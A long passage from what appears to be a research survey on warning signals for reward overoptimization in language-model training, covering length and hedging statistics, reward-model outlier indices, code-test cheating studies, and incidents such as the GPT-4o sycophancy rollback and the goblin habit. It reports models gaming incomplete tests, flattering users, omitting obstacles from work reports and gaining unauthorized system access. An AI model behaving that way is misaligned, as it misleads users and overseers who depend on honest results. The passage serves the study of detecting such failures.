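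The agent had the complete log, so it was not forecasting either. In one HealthBench run, it compared early answers with late ones and found that the late ones ended by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more. It then counted this phrase at different steps and traced its rise back to step 91. A developer watching the run live at step 91 would not yet have had the late answers that showed which phrase to count. To test forecasting, the researchers would have to give the agent only the log up to each step and check whether it raised an alarm.

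Tests of prediction would also need runs without reward hacking. All six runs in the comparison hacked the reward, so an agent that raised an alarm every time would have had a perfect detection rate. The two runs in which the policy ignored the planted bias would have been natural ones to include first.

The agent could still make simple behavioral statistics more useful. Once it has found a phrase in one run, a string search can check for that phrase in later runs with the same judge. This reduces the need to guess phrases like "bye" or "goblin" in advance, although the next policy may learn a different shortcut.

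To check that people could see the shortcuts, five of the paper's authors labeled 120 answers from four of the runs, split equally between answers from before, around and after the onset. They marked the shortcut in each answer as absent, emerging or dominant, without knowing which step the answer came from or how it had scored. All five chose the same label for 71% of the answers, and at least four agreed on 84%. Nearly all the disagreements were between neighboring labels.

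The agreement between CHERRL's labelers shows that people can reliably recognize a shortcut when they know what to look for. Each labeler had a definition of the target shortcut, so the study doesn't measure when people would notice one unprompted. The analysis also doesn't examine how the labels changed from before the shortcut's onset to after it. CHERRL therefore doesn't provide a lead time relative to when people would notice the shortcut.

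### Outliers inside a reward model

A developer can look at how a reward model represents answers internally instead of counting words. In *InfoRM* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to keep only the information that helps predict people's preferences. Overoptimized answers tended to lie far from the starting policy's answers in this model's internal representation. Ordinary reward models didn't show this pattern, but developers could use the InfoRM model to monitor policies trained against them.

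To compute their index, they cluster the policy's answers, measure the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest answer from the starting policy, and sum these distances, weighted by cluster size. In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, but it stayed much lower in a run with their own reward model.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with one that is easier to interpret. If $v$ is an answer's representation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's representations, the answer's squared distance is

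$$d^2 = (v-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu)$$

This measures distance in units of the starting policy's spread. If those representations are roughly normally distributed, the formula also gives a cutoff that only 1% of the starting policy's answers should exceed. The new index is the share of the trained policy's answers beyond that cutoff. If the policy hadn't changed, about 10 of 1,000 answers should be outliers, and more than 17 would be unusual. This gives the index a baseline that length and hedging lack.

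The study tracked the index in four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With ordinary reward models, the index stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4 also judged these runs less favorably against the starting policy in the later stages. With the special reward model, the index stayed low on all the datasets, which is some evidence that it wouldn't raise constant false alarms.

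Of the signals in this section, this one bears most directly on overoptimization of a learned reward, but the evidence supports detection rather than prediction. The researchers link the jump to outliers appearing in the answers, not to a decline some number of steps later. In the 2024 paper, they say their monitoring has "some latency" and call for lighter measures that work in real time.

GPT-4 also labeled which answers were overoptimized, following instructions to look for excessive caution, straying from the request, and repetitive or meaningless text. Lambert's list of symptoms is similar. A search for refusals and a count of repetitions might have caught many of the same answers with very little computation, so comparing these measures with the outlier index would be useful.

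### Lead times in agent and coding tasks

Abahana and Miao and colleagues studied learned reward models, and CHERRL uses a language model as the judge. Some of the most precise lead times come from studies in which a program assigns the reward and the policy finds a loophole in it. These studies can show how to measure a lead time, but the loopholes are much more clear-cut than a gradual drift toward padding or flattery.

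*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training an agent that searches for information and reads what it finds. One signal was the number of search-and-read steps per task, which spiked about 15 training steps before the reward fell. The paper suggests treating anything above about 1.5 times the usual number as a warning, with the exact multiple left to the developer. However, the spike was a warning of falling reward, not of overoptimization.

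In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for a warning of overoptimization in what a model has learned about its reward. They trained models to solve programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests as the reward and a complete set as the reference score. The models could exploit the incomplete tests in three ways, such as by returning an object that tests as equal to everything.

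At each checkpoint, the model saw a fixed set of cheating solutions and was asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it got past them. Two other language models graded the answers. The warning score, PRIME, is the share of solutions for which the model did well on all three questions.

In the main experiments, PRIME passed 0.35 near step 124. Cheating reached 25% of the model's own solutions near step 164, about 40 steps later. The researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive because they read it off the same curves, and they say that nearby thresholds give the same order of events.

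The share of solutions passing the complete tests peaked near step 100, then fell from 49% to 12%. The PRIME alarm came about 24 steps after that peak, so a developer who wanted to save the best version of the model would have done better to run the complete tests.

Beigi and colleagues tested whether PRIME predicted later cheating among checkpoints that currently cheated about equally often. Among checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time, those with low PRIME scores cheated 5% of the time 20 steps later, and those with high scores cheated 37% of the time. PRIME therefore added information beyond the current cheating rate. Studies of other warning signals should include the same check. For length or hedging, that means testing whether the signal predicts later quality among checkpoints of similar current quality.

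PRIME can also stay high after the behavior improves. When the researchers switched a cheating model to the complete tests, its cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but its PRIME score hardly changed. The high score would be a false alarm about current quality, but it correctly indicated that the model could still cheat. Once the incomplete tests came back, cheating returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

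The score takes more compute than a token count because it needs extra answers and two language models to grade them. Its lead also comes from models that could explain the loophole when asked. A policy can drift toward longer answers without being able to explain why they score well, and asking it about the reward might then reveal nothing.

Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes and built a simulator, SimHack, that predicts before training starts when cheating will take over. For each problem, it tracks how likely the model is to answer correctly, cheat or fail in some other way. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes and adjusts these probabilities by rules learned from real runs. Under these rules, cheating on one problem can make cheating on others more likely.

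The simulator was fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used to predict onsets under eight training recipes for a model with 4 billion. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3%, compared with about 24% for an estimate from five real runs of each recipe. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85.

How often a model cheated before training was not enough to predict the onset. Cheating took over sooner in some models that rarely cheated at first than in others that cheated more. The onset also depended on the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled per problem. It came earlier when training started with easy problems, possibly because honest solutions become rarer as the problems get harder and then compete less with the exploit. When the researchers used the simulator to help choose the order, the onset in real runs came 96.6%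 later on average than with four standard orderings. An alarm's threshold may therefore need resetting even when only the order of the problems changes.

SimHack needs earlier runs on the same problems and a reliable way to recognize cheating. Runs that never reach the onset count as reaching it at the last step, so the error figures mostly measure how well the simulator predicts timing, not how often it raises false alarms. The same approach could probably forecast how fast answers will lengthen or refusals will spread, since a program can also sort answers by length or refusal. Forecasting answer quality would still require reference scores from the earlier runs.

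## Incidents in deployed products

Most of the studies so far measured decline with a second model or a program. When a company releases an overoptimized model, millions of people use it without being told what to look for. Companies have described a few such incidents in enough detail to compare what they had measured with what users noticed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chat product ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

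| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout is complete |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | Staff monitor early usage and user feedback. By Sunday they conclude that the model is misbehaving, and late that night they change its system prompt |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

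Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

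The warning signs before launch were weak and came from human testers. Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small share of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no launch test for it. It weighed the testers' unease against the good evaluation and A/B test results and released the update.

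The A/B test was probably weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the metrics it uses in these tests, and it had also trained the update on them, so the test partly measured the proxy reward again on new conversations. The other metrics, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, were less directly tied to the training signal, but they also show what users like in the short term.

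### Whether an agreement statistic would have fired

No published data are enough to settle this. Settling it would require agreement rates for GPT-4o before and after the update, measured on the same questions. OpenAI could still collect them if it has kept both versions.

The rate of agreement probably rose. OpenAI says user feedback can favor more agreeable responses, and by the covariance rule, a reward that favors agreement makes it more common. The change was also large enough to become obvious within about three days of the first release. A paired-prompt test on a few thousand questions can detect changes much smaller than a casual user would notice.

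But the test could have failed if it used the wrong kind of questions. The usual version asks factual questions, while much of what went wrong in April involved feelings and plans, where there may be no right answer for the model to abandon. Standard sycophancy tests also often failed to detect the harm in policies that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated thumbs ratings. The feedback version of the test would have been closer to the problem if it were extended from users' writing to their plans, though it needs a judge.

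The result would also have depended on which model OpenAI tested. In an invented example, three changes each multiply the odds of agreeing with the user by 1.5, and their effects combine. From a starting rate of 50%, each change alone raises agreement to 60%, and all three together raise it to 77%. An alarm set at a rise of 15 percentage points would fire only on the combined model. Since OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them, it would have needed to run the test again on the final candidate.

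OpenAI's past releases would have provided little evidence of whether the alarm could be trusted. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Even if an alarm had not gone off for five healthy updates, its true false alarm rate could still have been as high as 52%. The many candidate changes that never reached users would have been a better source of healthy comparisons.

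Even a correct alarm might not have stopped the launch, because OpenAI overrode its testers' warning. An agreement rate would at least have quantified what the testers could describe only as a feeling. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and committed to blocking launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good.

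### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began investigating its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but "goblin" was still too rare to look especially alarming.

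An alarm on relative change, such as the 30% threshold von Csefalvay suggests for length, would have fired on both words. An alarm on absolute frequency might well have missed them. For example, if "goblin" had started at one answer in 10,000 (an invented figure), a 175% rise would have brought it to fewer than three in 10,000.

With GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase in mentions of goblins, and this time a count led to the cause. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including a playful one called "Nerdy". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its responses mentioned the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

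OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the outputs with these words. This comparison comes close to directly measuring the covariance between reward and feature that makes a statistic grow. As with the planted biases in CHERRL, a rare feature grows slowly at first even if the reward strongly favors it, which may partly explain why the habit took several model versions to become obvious.

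The preference for creatures applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs were used in later supervised fine-tuning, and the next model imitated them. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 turned up many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins.

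The loop makes it harder to choose a baseline. A policy's starting point is normally a good one, but here later models may have learned the habit before reinforcement learning began. Comparing each version only with the previous one can also miss gradual growth. If a word's frequency doubles with each version, an alarm set to fire when it triples will never fire, even though the word is eight times as common after three versions. A developer should also compare new models with one from before the habit started.

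Counting words was useful for tracing the model's use of "goblin", but people had complained before the first count, and their complaints were about overfamiliarity rather than goblins. The investigation included the word only because one employee had happened to see it.

Nobody could reasonably have put "goblin" on a list of words to watch, because the reward was meant to encourage a playful style and any of thousands of words could have become a marker of playfulness. After OpenAI found the first two words, it had to search further to discover that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit. Most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate, so an alarm on every creature word would have produced some false alarms.

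Checking every word avoids having to guess which ones to watch, but it requires a lot of text. Suppose again that "goblin" starts at one answer in 10,000 and rises by 175%. A developer testing 20,000 words, with a 5% chance of any false alarm, would need nearly 400,000 answers from each version to detect this rise reliably, compared with about 100,000 for a single word chosen in advance. A product with hundreds of millions of users easily generates that much text, but only after launch. With so many answers, the comparison would also flag many harmless changes, such as words from the week's news.

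Once OpenAI knew that its models overused the word "goblin", it could have searched for the word in every new model. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. When OpenAI began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, employees immediately noticed the mentions of goblins, and OpenAI added a prompt instruction to suppress them. OpenAI doesn't report whether anyone had counted these mentions in GPT-5.5's earlier checkpoints, which would have been the fairest test of the count as an early warning.

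It is also debatable whether quality fell at all. OpenAI says a single goblin "could be harmless, even charming", and some users may have enjoyed them. A study that used the helpfulness of individual answers as its reference score would probably have counted an alarm about goblins as false, because the annoyance comes from repetition across conversations, which a judge who reads one answer at a time can't see.

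### A rollback during training

Anthropic caught a similar problem before users saw it. In February 2026, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this behavior, changed the training environments (the tasks and their scoring rules) and resumed training.

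The restored checkpoint was three days old, so Anthropic must have caught the behavior within about three days of training after it appeared. In the goblin case, roughly four months passed between the first count and the retirement of the Nerdy personality. Anthropic doesn't say which measurement or reader first revealed the signs, so this isn't evidence that a simple statistic would have been fast enough. But both signs are easy to count, since a string search would find "reviewer" and a list of hedging phrases would probably match many of the caveats.

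Most experiments suggest that optimization makes models hedge less, so a developer who relied on them might set an alarm only for a fall in hedging. That alarm would have missed the change in this run, where the reward made the model hedge more. Anyone who adds a reward for honesty should expect more caveats and check whether they are warranted.

In both cases, a habit also spread beyond the setting where training had encouraged it. Mentions of goblins appeared without the Nerdy prompt, and notes to the reviewer appeared on tasks without a reviewer. A developer can check for this by separately counting a suspicious phrase on prompts that give no reason to use it. For example, "reviewer" is an ordinary word in code review tasks, so its frequency on other tasks would be a much more useful signal than its overall frequency.

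Anthropic's experience also shows how false alarms can be miscounted. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags from the automated monitors as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. For example, if reviewers dismiss 40 of 100 flags but 10 of those 40 were correct, the monitor appears to be wrong 40% of the time instead of 30%, and reviewers who believe the higher figure may dismiss even more flags. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

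### What developers measure before a release

Developers describe their tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) show which of the five behaviors the two companies look at.

| Behavior | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Refusals of legitimate requests | Refusals of requests unlikely to cause harm |
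| Hedging | Excessive or judgmental caveats | Refusals or overly hedged answers on controversial topics |
| Agreement with the user | No heading in the chapters on safety and alignment | Excessive praise, validation of bad ideas, encouragement of delusions |
| Length | No heading in those chapters | Not among the main audit metrics |
| Lexical diversity | No heading in those chapters | Not among the main audit metrics |

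Most of these scores take a lot of computation to produce. For the Mythos Preview results, two investigator models each probed the target in about 1,150 sessions, and a judge model then scored the target's behavior on several dozen measures. Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.6 summarize several hundred thousand transcripts from training and rate each summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Model-written summaries don't require anyone to know in advance which word to look for, such as "goblin". But a summary could still omit a small habit, and reading every transcript takes far more computation than counting words.

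Some tests can now block a model, though usually at an earlier stage than public release. OpenAI required Astra to pass new alignment evaluations before employees could use it internally. Anthropic kept an early version of Mythos Preview out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while about a dozen teams ran tests in parallel. That review found no reason to stop, but it missed the most concerning behavior, which appeared only in later internal use. Anthropic says this was partly because the behavior was rare and very long sessions are hard to simulate.

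The most relevant commitment for the five statistics is still the one OpenAI made after the GPT-4o rollback, which would allow a measured rise in sycophancy to stop a launch but specifies no statistic or threshold. In practice, developers often respond to a worse score by adjusting the model or by releasing it and disclosing the regression. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.2 system card that the Instant version's safety score on difficult prompts about hate had dropped from 0.897 to 0.802 since GPT-5.1. Its score on emotional reliance, which wasn't part of the launch process at the time of the GPT-4o update, fell from 0.945 to 0.938. The first drop may deserve attention and the second is small enough to be noise, but a rule that blocked a release after any decline would have treated them the same way.

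The GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, are a more recent example. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the models became less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). OpenAI also disclosed that the models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and released them anyway.

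A refusal count gave a useful warning before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological risks, received access to the model on October 26. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a variant without the separate classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. This variant rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening, unlike earlier models tested the same way. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. OpenAI released the model publicly on November 17.

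The product refused these requests throughout when its production safeguards were in place, so a test of the product alone would have missed the problem. The case isn't evidence about overoptimization, though, because the variants SecureBio tested shared one model checkpoint and differed in their safeguards. The missing refusals therefore probably came from the configuration and not from too much training.

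Correcting one habit can also produce its opposite. Anthropic reported that sycophancy had improved markedly in Claude Sonnet 5, but noted "wet blanket" responses as an exception. A launch test that measures only excessive agreement would show the improvement and miss the new problem. OpenAI now combines several approaches. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

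### Incidents that stay private

Public incidents are a poor sample of what happens inside companies. A developer that catches a problem early has little reason to write about it, and even less reason to describe a false alarm that delayed a good model. Failures that millions of people have seen are much harder to hide.

Judging an alarm only by published incidents can make a useful one look worthless. Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, 20 of which would make its product worse. An alarm fires on 10 of those 20 and on 8 of the other 80. The company fixes the 10 bad updates it caught and doesn't disclose them. The other 10 reach users, and the company publishes accounts of two. The alarm didn't fire in either case, so an outsider might conclude that it never works, even though it caught half of the bad updates and 10 of its 18 warnings were correct. The outsider also wouldn't hear about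 the 8 false alarms.

The February rollback shows how easily a problem can go undisclosed after a developer catches it. In the Mythos Preview system card, published in April, Anthropic's passage on monitoring during training lists many unwanted behaviors, from fabricated data to hundreds of repeated attempts at a failed action, but doesn't mention the rollback. Anthropic disclosed it at the end of August, and might never have done so without the security incidents that prompted the post, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

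Companies also choose how to describe these incidents, and outsiders can't check most of the figures. OpenAI calls its explanation of the GPT-4o update an "early assessment", and it hasn't published an experiment that repeats the training without the thumbs reward. The goblin investigation is better supported because it compared rewards for the same tasks, though that failure was also less embarrassing to disclose than most.

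Developers are becoming more open about incidents, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes incident disclosure as part of how the company handles new models. But accounts of failures aren't enough to estimate false alarm rates. For that, a developer would have to publish the value of each statistic for every candidate model over some period, including models that turned out fine, and the thresholds it had set beforehand.

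## What happens when the statistic is penalized or used to choose models

After OpenAI traced the goblins in its models' output to a reward, it removed the reward and filtered the training data. Developers will want to respond similarly when any statistic indicates a problem. But a statistic that gave reliable warnings can stop doing so once a developer acts on it. How much reliability it loses depends on how the developer uses it.

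### Four ways to use a statistic

| Use | Example with answer length | Effect on the statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Staff look at the length curve and change nothing | None |
| Stopping runs | Staff end any run in which answers grow by 30% | All finished runs show growth below 30% |
| Choosing checkpoints | Staff release the checkpoint with the shortest answers | The chosen checkpoint's low value is partly luck |
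| Penalizing | The reward falls by a fixed amount per token | The policy learns to write shorter answers, whether or not they are better |

Optimization pressure on the statistic is lowest when developers only watch it, higher when they use it to choose models, and highest when they penalize it. In practice, watching tends to lead to one of the other uses, because a developer who dislikes how response length changes during training will probably change something before the next run.

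If a developer stops a run when the alarm fires, they lose the evidence of whether quality would have fallen, so they can't tell whether the alarm was correct or false. They can keep some of this evidence by letting a random one in ten of the flagged runs continue.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best measured score makes that checkpoint look better than it is. Suppose 20 checkpoints all agree with mistaken users 20% of the time, and a developer tests each on a separate sample of 200 questions. Each measured rate has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so the lowest of the 20 measured rates will average about 14.7%. A developer who picks that checkpoint will see an improvement of about 5 points that doesn't exist. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new questions would correct the error.

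Using the statistic to choose a checkpoint applies fairly weak pressure. Picking one checkpoint out of 20 makes any property of the released model at most 20 times as likely as in a checkpoint drawn at random. If one checkpoint in 1,000 keeps its answers short while getting worse in some other way, at most one chosen checkpoint in 50 will do so. A penalty has no such limit, because it changes the reward for every answer the policy writes during training.

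### A penalty on one of two features

Suppose, as an invented example, that the proxy reward is $r = s + u$, where $s$ is answer length and $u$ is a flaw that nobody measures, such as unwarranted confidence. Before optimization, both are independent $N(0,1)$ variables. Under the reweighting formula from the theory section, optimization raises both averages by $\lambda$, and the KL divergence is $\lambda^2$. At 2 nats, the averages of length and the flaw have each risen by 1.41 standard deviations. An alarm set to fire when average length has risen by one standard deviation fires at 1 nat.

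Now the developer adds a penalty that exactly cancels the reward for length, which leaves $r = u$. Length stays flat, so the length alarm never fires. The KL divergence is only $\lambda^2/2$. At 2 nats, $\lambda$ is 2, so the flaw has risen by 2 standard deviations, more than it did without the penalty.

The flaw grows faster only if the developer trains to the same KL divergence in both runs. With the same $\lambda$, the flaw grows equally in both, and the penalized run moves half as far from its starting policy. But some training methods speed up the drift. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. Removing length from the reward lowers that standard deviation from 1.41 to 1, and so makes the push toward the flaw 41% stronger. With or without this effect, the length alarm no longer gives warning.

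The result also depends on whether long answers tend to have the flaw. In the next table, $s$ and $u$ can be correlated at the start, and the penalty is just high enough to keep average length flat. Both columns show how much the flaw has increased at 2 nats, in standard deviations.

| Correlation of length with the flaw | No penalty | Length held flat |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
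| 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 0.8 | 1.90 | 1.20 |

A length penalty helps if the flaw is padding, which makes answers longer, but it makes flaws that are more common in short answers much worse. Unwarranted confidence is probably one of these flaws, because hedges add words.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues saw this pattern in real training. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

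| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended trivia test | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, stated confidence and accuracy stayed at their levels from before training, so the penalty caused the damage. Neither accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, nor the rate at which the model gave in to users changed by a statistically significant amount.

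Length fell by 17%, which looks like a modest success for the penalty. An alarm set to catch a 30% change in either direction would not have fired. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the reward model's preference for confidence, which the policy exploited once longer answers no longer increased its reward. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because shorter answers may also have left out steps that help a small model recall a fact, which could have lowered accuracy even if confidence had stayed the same.

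Ordinary tests score a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can reveal this kind of failure, even if the test includes each answer's true quality. Their proof keeps the corrected reward model and the test set the same, so the test scores are identical, and varies only the starting policy. Depending on that policy, training produces a clean improvement, an improvement with a new bias, a new bias with no improvement, or a plain loss of quality.

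Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, though two of these did so only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another 12 measured the trained policy's quality and found an improvement, but didn't report enough about other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 didn't measure the trained policy's quality.

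The retested methods included the length correction that nearly removed the pooled correlation between reward and length. Best-of-n with the corrected reward models produced lower length-controlled win rates than with the uncorrected models in two cases and higher rates in two others. Accuracy on grade-school math dropped by 3.6 percentage points in one case.

### Seven attempts to stop answers from growing

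Singhal and colleagues tried seven ways to keep PPO from lengthening answers. The table gives the average answer length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO, as judged by simulated annotators. "Failed" means that the reward didn't rise during training. The starting models' answers averaged 100, 203 and 59 tokens.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
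| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72, 44% |
| Long answers left out of training | 127, 48% | Failed | Failed |
| Rescaled reward | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Preference data balanced by length | Not reported | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Answers to the wrong question added as bad examples | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Only low-confidence pairs kept | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

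None of the changes worked on all three datasets. The best results came from changing the preference data. On Stack, balancing the data by length produced answers shorter than the starting model's, and the annotators preferred them to standard PPO's. But on WebGPT, the same change cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The first four changes in the table modify PPO and leave the reward model's preferences alone. In every run that worked, answers still grew from the starting length, and the reward ended lower than with standard PPO. On WebGPT, three of these changes held answers to between 120 and 128 tokens. An alarm set at 30% above the starting average would have fired at 130, so it would have missed all three runs. Yet the policies still relied on length, which Singhal and colleagues found dominated the reward gains about as much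 as with standard PPO.

### Length corrections in training without a reward model

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, built a length penalty into DPO. In the datasets they used, preferred answers were only about 5% and 8% longer than rejected ones, but ordinary DPO produced answers twice as long on average. For a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, their corrected loss is

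$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}+\alpha\big(|y_c|-|y_r|\big)\right)$$

The last term makes the policy learn less from pairs in which the preferred answer is longer. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With the added term and $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair starts with a weight of 0.27 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

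The length correction kept average length close to the starting model's. At the same KL weight, it did not significantly change the win rate as judged by GPT-4. Park and colleagues also compared models that wrote equally long answers, matching corrected models trained with a loose KL constraint to ordinary DPO models trained with a tight one. In this comparison, the corrected models' win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries.

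The corrected models had also moved significantly further from the starting policy. A developer watching only length would have concluded that both kinds of run had stayed equally close to it. This resembles the two-feature example, except that here the extra movement improved the answers.

Rafailov and colleagues then tested whether the same correction prevents overoptimization. They trained their 2.8-billion-parameter model with and without it, and quality rose and then fell in both versions. The corrected model did better after an adjustment for length but worse than ordinary DPO over part of the KL range. They conclude that the correction doesn't relieve overoptimization and might make it worse. GPT-4 was the judge again, and its preference for long answers may account for some of the corrected model's lower scores, but it less easily explains why quality fell within the corrected runs.

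The two studies are compatible and share several researchers. Correcting for length can improve a policy's answers at a given length, but training past a certain point still makes them worse. The developer has to find that point without using length as a signal.

### Debiased rewards that people preferred

The best evidence for corrections comes from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*. They gave a reward model two outputs, whose sum had to predict which answer people preferred. Training pushed one output to correlate with length and the other not to. During reinforcement learning, they used only the second output.

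The remaining reward had almost no correlation with length (−0.03). It still scored the preferred answer higher in 69.2% of test pairs, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model, even though the preferred answer was the longer one in 66% of the pairs. When the preferred answer was shorter, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%. That is still worse than chance, so the model still made the mistakes that length bias causes.

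Eight college students then compared policies trained with this reward to policies trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty. The researchers matched the policies' average response lengths at three levels, so the students could not simply choose the model with longer responses. The students preferred the ODIN policies at every level, by a wider margin at greater lengths. Each level used only 60 prompts, so the size of the preference is uncertain. In a larger set of GPT-4 judgments, a plain length penalty also helped, but less than ODIN.

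This is direct evidence that correcting a reward can produce answers people like better. But the researchers picked the best checkpoints for the comparison, so the result doesn't show whether the corrected reward delays or prevents a later decline.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a related method that doesn't measure length. They trained a large reward model together with a small one that received noisy text and could therefore learn only crude patterns, then discarded the small one. They report better performance regardless of answer length. A method like this could in principle remove a shortcut that nobody has identified, if it is simple enough for the small model to learn.

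Two other studies found no drop in performance on automatic tests. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports better performance with answers 10–40% shorter. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained policies against length-debiased reward models and found no drop in performance on three benchmarks, including TriviaQA, on which Lamparth and colleagues' penalized model did so badly. The benchmark prompts included worked examples, which may have kept the answers in a fixed format and hidden a change in style.

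These results favor changing what the reward model learns over subtracting a fixed penalty per token from its score. A fixed penalty lowers the score equally for every token, including those that readers need.

### Rankings that control for length and style

Developers also choose models by public rankings, which puts pressure on whatever features the rankings favor. AlpacaEval has a GPT-4 model compare answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected its preference for long answers by fitting

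$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\text{model} + \phi\tanh\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{sd}(\Delta\text{length})} + \text{instruction}\right)$$

and then setting the length term to zero. The result estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

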